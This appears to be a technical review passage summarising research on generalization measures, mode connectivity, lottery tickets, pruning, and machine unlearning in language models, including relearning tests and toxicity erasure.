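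Flatness has had mixed results. The simplest measures of sharpness (how steeply the loss rises around the solution) have a known flaw. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the measured sharpness but leaves every prediction the same. Researchers devised measures that ignore such rescaling, but Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, found that even these are poor indicators of generalization in modern settings. The measures worked for some groups of similar networks but failed when all the networks were compared together.

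Other experiments do link flatness to generalization. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites experiments on grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Relative flatness, a measure unaffected by rescaling, consistently predicted when generalization began, and steering networks away from flat solutions delayed it. These results and the evidence against flatness can both hold if flatness matters within one training setup but cannot rank networks from different setups. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes judging sharpness relative to the complexity of the learned function instead of preferring flat minima in general.

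Norm-based measures have done worse. In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis (2025) changed one training setting at a time and measured the path norm, often regarded as the strongest measure of this kind. For one network trained with SGD on clothing images, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, a common alternative to SGD, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell as the training set grew. Lowering Adam's learning rate raised it back above 100,000, though the test error barely changed.

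A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but gave nearly identical values for MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound based on the probability that randomly drawn weights fit the training data, an idea Dziugaite and Roy later used in their work on teachers. The bound ranked the datasets correctly and tracked the fall in error as the amount of data grew. But it ignores how the network was trained, so it cannot explain why one training method beats another.

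The most encouraging recent result comes from using sharpness and complexity together. Two measures in the 2019 study combined sharpness and weight norm in a fixed formula and ordered only about 70% of comparisons correctly. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, 2026) kept the two separate. They predicted only that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another would have a smaller generalization gap, and counted how often this was wrong.

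The failure rate depended heavily on the size of the perturbation used to measure sharpness. In one set of ResNet-18 networks, with weight norm as the complexity measure, the prediction failed in 49.5% of cases for vanishingly small perturbations and in 3.4% for large ones. Across mixed collections, a complexity measure based on the size of the network's outputs failed less often than weight norm, in about 2% to 7% of cases when paired with large perturbations. But for one group of wide networks, all sixteen combinations failed in at least 27% of cases, and Cheng and colleagues do not know whether better measurements would fix this or a third factor is missing. Their failure rate is also an average over pairs of networks, so the objection from 2020 applies to it too.

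### When training settles on a solution

These measures describe a finished network, but much of the outcome is fixed long before that. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found out when by splitting training runs in two. They trained a network for $k$ steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on different random batches. This gave two sets of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. They then measured the error $E$ at 30 points along the straight line between them and computed the height of the barrier:

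$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}E\big(\alpha W_1+(1-\alpha)W_2\big)-\frac{E(W_1)+E(W_2)}{2}$$

If both copies of the network have an error of 8% and the worst point on the straight line between them has 9%, the barrier is one percentage point. Dziugaite and her coauthors counted any barrier under two points as linear mode connectivity, and in that case called the network stable from step $k$. Researchers have since used the same test to study unlearning.

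When the researchers made the copies before any training, only a small MNIST network was stable. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But every network became stable early, after 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. From then on, the random order of the data no longer affected which connected region the network ended up in. The researchers also repeated the test with full-length training for every copy, because copies made later would otherwise have less time to drift apart, and the results were the same.

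### Lottery tickets

A lottery ticket is a small part of a network that, starting from its original random weights, can train on its own to the full network's accuracy. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin had conjectured that ordinary networks contain lottery tickets. Their search method trains the whole network, removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values and repeats. The mask is the list of weights that stay. The search worked on small problems but failed on larger ones, and nobody knew why.

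Frankle and colleagues found that heavily pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable. They then reset the surviving weights to their values from a little way into training. With this change, the pruned large networks became stable and reached full accuracy at about the same point.

| Network | Accuracy lost if reset to the very start | Pruned network stable from | Full network stable from |
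|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | step 500 of 63,000 | step 2,000 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | step 1,000 of 63,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | epoch 5 | epoch 18 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | epoch 6 | epoch 28 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The ResNet-20 in the table kept 16.8% of its weights and the VGG-16 only 1.5%. The match between stability and accuracy has limits. A ResNet-20 with more than 80% of its weights left reached full accuracy even when the weights to remove were chosen at random, and below 13.4% no method of choosing them worked. The results also weaken the original conjecture for large networks, because their tickets needed some training first. Searching for a ticket saves no computation, since it requires training the full network.

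*The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) found a similar link in tickets stretched to fit a deeper network, ResNet-32. Tickets from ResNet-20 lost at most 8.72% accuracy along the line between two trained copies, while tickets from the shallower ResNet-14 lost up to 69.72% and were also less accurate.

In 2022, Mansheej Paul, Dziugaite and colleagues studied what information the mask contains. They compared the networks from successive rounds of pruning and found that, at high sparsity, there was no error barrier between two networks if and only if both reached full accuracy. A mask restricts training to the weight settings in which the removed weights are zero. With a good mask, these settings still include part of the low-error region found in the previous round, and SGD can return to that region even after a strong disturbance early in training. They also reported that one can remove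 more weights in a single round when the region is flatter.

Networks that start from different random weights usually have a high barrier between them, partly because two networks that compute nearly the same function may just have their hidden neurons in a different order. Other researchers had proposed that the barriers disappear once the neurons are matched up. In 2024, Ekansh Sharma, Dziugaite and colleagues pointed out that the evidence supported only a weak form of this claim, in which each pair of networks has its own reordering. The strong form requires one reordering per network that works for all the others at once. They found that a single reordering could align two networks throughout training and through successive rounds of pruning. Among three networks, the barriers shrank as the networks got wider, which suggests that the strong form may hold for very wide ones.

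### What happens when weights are removed

If tickets exist near the start of training, finding them without first training the full network would be useful. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues tested several methods that try to do this by scoring each weight before training, in *Why Are We Missing the Mark?* (2020). The methods did better than random pruning but worse than pruning after training. The researchers then shuffled which weights each method removed within every layer, and in a separate test drew new starting values. Accuracy stayed the same or improved in both tests, so the methods helped only by choosing how many weights to remove from each layer. The same shuffling lowers the accuracy of networks pruned after training.

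Pruning often improves a network's accuracy on new data. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization* (2022), by Tian Jin, Dziugaite and colleagues, showed that the reduction in size alone does not account for this benefit. The traditional explanation, that a smaller network has less room to overfit, is also hard to reconcile with the finding that larger networks often generalize better. Two effects were needed to explain the results. At some levels of pruning, the network had a lower training loss than the full one because repeated pruning and retraining had trained it for longer. At others, pruning acted as regularization and reduced the harm from noisy examples.

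In 2023, Jin, Dziugaite and colleagues found that pruning language models harms some abilities more than others. They compared recall of facts from training with the use of information in the prompt, such as finding an answer in a long text or working out a function from examples. Removing more than 30% of the weights clearly damaged fact recall, while removing 60% to 70% left the ability to use the prompt largely intact. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so it is not a side effect of pruning. A single accuracy figure for a pruned model can therefore hide a large loss of knowledge.

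### Training on fewer examples

One can also prune the training set. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, from 2021, Paul, Surya Ganguli and Dziugaite proposed two scores for how much an example matters, both averaged over several networks with different random starts. The first, GraNd, is the size of the gradient that the example produces, which limits how much one training step on it can change the network. The second, EL2N, is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities $p(x)$ and the correct answer $y$, written as a vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere:

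$$\mathrm{GraNd}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_w\,\ell(w;x,y)\|_2,\qquad \mathrm{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\|p(x)-y\|_2$$

If there are three classes and the first is correct, predictions of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an EL2N score of about 0.12, while predictions of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give about 1.21. The method drops the low-scoring examples, which the network already predicts well. Using EL2N scores from early in training, Paul and colleagues dropped half of CIFAR-10 and slightly improved test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, dropping a quarter lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Wrong labels can also produce high scores, so keeping the hardest examples is risky when the data is noisy. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) compared EL2N with a score based on each example's error barrier for choosing data for the short training phase before a ticket search.

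The most surprising claim was that GraNd worked even before any training. Andreas Kirsch could not reproduce this in 2023, using either the original code, updated, or a new implementation. GraNd scores from untrained networks mostly reflected the size of the input's pixel values, and pruning with them did no better than dropping examples at random. Kirsch identified a possible cause in a bug, since fixed, in how the software library restored saved networks. Because of this bug, the "untrained" networks may already have been trained. Kirsch did replicate the EL2N results and found GraNd useful when computed later in training.

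## Can knowledge be removed from a language model so that it stays removed?

So far, researchers have not found a reliable way to remove knowledge from a language model permanently. They can stop a model from giving a particular answer, but a little further training often brings the answer back. Dziugaite's papers on unlearning cover how to measure it and which changes to a model are hardest to reverse.

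Unlearning can aim to remove the influence of particular training examples, for instance when people ask a company to delete their photographs. Success is clearly defined here, because the ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without those examples. Alternatively, unlearning can aim to remove a piece of knowledge or an ability, whichever examples it came from. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller et al., 2025), which Dziugaite co-authored, gives the example of removing a model's ability to help build bioweapons while keeping its general knowledge of biology. It is hard to say which facts belong in which group, or which training examples taught them. A model may also infer a forbidden fact from permitted ones, which is not necessarily a failure of unlearning.

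Dziugaite and her co-authors give legal and safety reasons for studying unlearning. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, present it as a way to comply with deletion requests and to correct models trained on harmful, wrong or outdated data. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, focus more on misuse. They contrast unlearning with safety training, which mostly suppresses harmful outputs, and argue that unlearning should make hazardous abilities inaccessible even to someone who has the model's weights. This standard is demanding because such a person can also retrain the model.

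### Matching a retrained model

Triantafillou and colleagues report on the first NeurIPS unlearning competition, which drew nearly 1,200 teams between September and November 2023. Entrants started with a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. They had to remove the influence of some of those people from it in about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, $S$ the examples to forget and $U$ the unlearning algorithm. Training and unlearning both involve random choices, so each produces a distribution over weights. The algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

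$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, nobody can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. The definition borrows its form from differential privacy, which Dziugaite and Roy had used to justify priors that depend on the data.

Nobody can check every set $R$, so the organizers estimated $\varepsilon$ from the models' outputs. They produced 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models, showed them each forgotten photograph, and recorded how confident each model was in the right label. Then they searched for the simple threshold rule that best separated the two groups. If that rule has a false positive rate $\mathrm{FPR}$ and a false negative rate $\mathrm{FNR}$, the estimate is

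$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \ln\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

With $\delta$ close to zero, a rule that is wrong 40% of the time in each direction gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4, and one that is wrong 10% of the time gives about 2.2. An entry's points for a photograph halved with each step of 0.5 in $\varepsilon$, so a photograph with an $\varepsilon$ of 2.2 would earn a sixteenth as many points as one with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.4. The organizers averaged the points and lowered the score if the unlearned network was less accurate than a retrained one on the remaining training data or on test data. Without this adjustment, an entry could have scored well by ruining the network's accuracy.

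Most entries damaged the network to erase the examples, then repaired it by training on the remaining data. Several of the seven top entries that Triantafillou and colleagues analyzed beat existing methods. The one with the best forgetting score removed 99% of the weights but also lost the most points for accuracy. The usual shortcut for judging unlearning is to compare the accuracy of unlearned and retrained models on the forgotten examples. This was a poor guide, since methods that looked alike by that measure got very different forgetting scores.

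The comparison somewhat favors the entrants, because they had tuned their methods to this score and the developers of the older methods had not. On a second dataset, with little or no retuning, only some of the top entries still beat existing methods. The evaluation also requires hundreds of retrained models, which takes far more computation than the single retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

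### Editing the layers that look up facts

In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed, Dziugaite and two colleagues studied how to remove facts from language models. They wanted to find out how a model recalls a fact and then change only the part that supplies it.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each word's representation separately. Earlier research suggests that models recall facts in two stages. The first stage is called fact lookup. Given the prompt "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", MLPs in early layers add information about golf to the representation of the name. In the second stage, answer extraction, later heads and MLPs carry that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word.

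An edit to extraction can stop the model from completing this sentence but leave the sport in its representation of the athlete, so a differently worded question may still lead the model to name it. If the edit changes lookup instead, the sport should never enter the representation.

The usual localization methods, such as causal tracing, swap internal values between runs on clean and corrupted prompts and measure how much the answer changes. Guo and colleagues called this output tracing, and suspected that it mostly finds the components that perform extraction, because they affect the answer most directly. For one set of facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs but only 9% of those in the lookup layers. Causal tracing selected more evenly, with 30% and 36% respectively.

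Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers for sports facts using probes, which are simple classifiers that, in this case, predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal values at one layer. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in one model and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two, so they took those layers to be where the sport enters the representation.

For CounterFact, a dataset of assorted facts, Guo and colleagues used path patching instead of probes because the answers do not fall into a few categories. Path patching corrupts a single connection between two components and measures the effect on the output. They first looked for heads and MLPs that directly changed how strongly the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one, and treated these as the extraction stage. Then they corrupted only the paths from each MLP into that stage. The MLPs with the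 largest effect were supplying the facts, so they chose those MLPs to edit.

Training then changed only the chosen weights, using a loss with three parts:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{injection}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The first part rewards a new, false answer, such as that a basketball player plays baseball. The second preserves other facts from the same dataset, and the third preserves general language ability by training on ordinary text. The constants $\lambda$ set their relative weights. To remove a fact without replacing it, Guo and colleagues used a different first part, based on $\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. It changes the model strongly while $p$ is high and barely at all once $p$ is low, so it does less damage than methods that keep changing the model strongly after that point.

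They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The sports dataset covers 1,567 athletes in basketball, baseball and football. In some runs they edited the model to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a different sport, and in others to associate every athlete in one sport with golf. They also edited 16 or 64 CounterFact facts. They trained equal numbers of weights for the lookup, output-tracing and random selections, and all the MLPs or the whole model for the other baselines.

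### How well the edits held

Nearly every method did well on the prompt used in training, so it was more useful to test the model by asking for the same fact in another way. The table below shows results for removing the model's knowledge of which sport every basketball player plays. Lower scores are better in the two columns for forgotten facts. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Weights changed | Forgotten facts, original prompt | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | Other facts | MMLU |
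|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random selection | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching seemed to remove the facts completely, yet the model still picked the right sport in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Lookup editing had its largest advantage when the researchers edited individual athletes. On multiple-choice questions, models edited this way gave the new answer at a rate over 40 percentage points higher than models edited by any other method.

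On CounterFact, lookup editing also did best on multiple-choice questions and caused slightly fewer mistaken changes to similar facts. Editing 64 facts in four batches was a little more robust than editing them all at once, but the batched edits also used twice as much training in total.

In the relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on half of the forgotten athletes and tested it on the other half. If the edit had only hidden the knowledge, the model should recover the untrained half too. Models edited using causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of that half, compared with about 20% for lookup editing. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe could also read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, while after lookup edits it mostly could not. The probe evidence is not fully independent, because the researchers had used the same kind of probe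 to choose the lookup layers.

The relearning test distinguished the methods only on the athlete task. When the researchers had changed a whole sport, every model relearned everything, since half of the basketball players are enough to teach it that the rest play basketball. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%. Even on the athlete task, models with edits to all or randomly chosen weights were "competitive" with lookup editing. The gap between 63% and 20% is therefore strong evidence against output tracing, but much weaker evidence that lookup editing beats editing without localization.

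Most methods also performed about equally when the researchers changed every athlete in a sport to a golfer, with lookup editing only slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. Finding the components to edit took manual analysis for each dataset. The researchers found attention heads that might also take part in lookup, but left them out because earlier work pointed to the MLPs. A dangerous skill is unlikely to have a lookup stage as easy to find as the one for an athlete's sport.

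### Does it help to know where knowledge is stored?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that they could change a fact by editing weights outside the location that localization methods identified. *Mechanistic Unlearning* was partly a response to this finding. Guo and colleagues agreed with it for output tracing, but argued that it did not extend to localization based on how recall works. Lee, Hwang and colleagues were more skeptical in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025). Their controlled experiments led them to reject the basic assumption that one can remove knowledge effectively by finding and changing specific weights.

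Researchers on both sides lacked an independent record of where a fact was stored. Using one localization method to check another shows only whether the two agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They continued training models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and let the data on each group of people change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied unlearning methods and checked whether these changed the assigned weights.

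Their precision score is the probability that a method changed a randomly chosen weight that holds the information more than one that does not. A score of 0.5 means the method does not distinguish between the two kinds of weight. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. Boglioni and colleagues also gave a very simple unlearning method the true locations of the information. This "oracle" scored 0.915 and made the model forget slightly better than the best existing method did. Its model also leaked the fewest addresses when they tested whether the information could resurface.

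So correct localization seems to help, but current methods do not achieve it. This fits both the failures that Hase and Lee reported and the hope behind *Mechanistic Unlearning*. Phone numbers and driver's license numbers, though, were as hard to recover after the best ordinary method as after the oracle. Boglioni and colleagues did not test lookup editing, and they accept that knowledge in ordinary models may not be confined to any small set of weights. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training.

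### Moving the model further away

Dziugaite's next paper on the subject returned to forgetting particular examples, where unlearning can be judged against a model retrained without them. Siddiqui and colleagues tried to make small image classifiers, not language models, forget unusual images, such as atypical airplanes. These images are useful for testing because a network that never saw them often gets them wrong. A network retrained without them labeled about half correctly. Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to about 50%, but it jumped to nearly 100% after further training on only the remaining data. The retrained network stayed near 50%, so the unlearned networks must have kept information about the forgotten images.

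Two properties of the weights predicted which networks would recover the removed knowledge. Vulnerable methods had moved the weights only a short distance from the original network's, and often left the new network linearly mode connected to the original, a property Dziugaite had earlier studied in pruning. Retraining from scratch left a high loss barrier between the two networks. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, also used linear connectivity and concluded that most approximate methods work differently from retraining.

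Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried deliberately moving the network's weights away from their original values. One method adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the remaining data. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. A third method, intended to create a barrier, did less well. But the most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

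Distance is an imperfect guide because random damage also moves a model far from where it started. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argued in August 2026 that it matters more which weights move. Their score is

$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,\Delta^2)-\cos(R,\Delta^2)$$

Here $\Delta^2$ lists the squared change in each weight, $F$ lists how important each weight is for the forgotten data relative to the retained data, and $R$ lists the reverse. The cosine measures how closely two lists line up. Across 30 unlearned language models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of knowledge recovered, compared with −0.36 for distance. A perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. The score remained the better predictor when Chen and colleagues left out the models made with their own method.

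That method prunes weights that matter for the data to be forgotten but not for other data. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it cut accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy was still only 41.7% after a relearning test. But the model also lost a lot of general ability, with its MMLU score falling from 78.8% to 66.8%.

The damage unlearning does to other knowledge depends partly on how the model stores what it knows. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six small language models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, two unlearning methods did about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge in the most separated models. With the distance-based method from *From Dormant to Deleted*, separation reduced the damage only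 by a factor of about 1.3.

### Erasing features from representations

The paper by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, from February 2026, concerns toxic language. Their method, REPO, uses pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. A small classifier tries to tell, from the model's internal representation of each token, which kind of continuation it is reading. The language model learns to make the classifier fail, while keeping its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's:

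$$\min_{\text{model}}\ \alpha L_{\text{retain}}-(1-\alpha)L_{\text{classifier}}$$

The first loss is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on harmless text, the second is the classifier's error, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The language model's next-word probabilities depend on its final representation, so if toxic and harmless continuations are indistinguishable in that representation, the model cannot produce more toxic text after one than after the other.

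On GPT-2 Small, REPO reduced the average toxicity score on the toxic set to 0.096. The next-best method reported, which trains the model to make unwanted text less likely, reached 0.139. An automated tool scored the text by estimating how likely people are to find it toxic. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also report state-of-the-art resistance to relearning and to adversarial prompts. But they tested only three small, old models (GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Gemma 2B), and REPO needs paired examples of what to remove.

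Other researchers have achieved some resistance to relearning by changing a model's representations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets the minor components of these representations, the directions that account for little of the variation. At equal levels of forgetting, adding this technique to an unlearning method consistently left less of the knowledge in the model after retraining.

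Results vary widely between tests. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known unlearning methods it covers could prevent a model from relearning hazardous biology knowledge. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), retraining a model on two of five forgotten topics restored only 9 of 60 answers on the other three, even after 1,000 steps. That test used ordinary facts and a different unlearning method, so it does not show that the method would work for dangerous knowledge.
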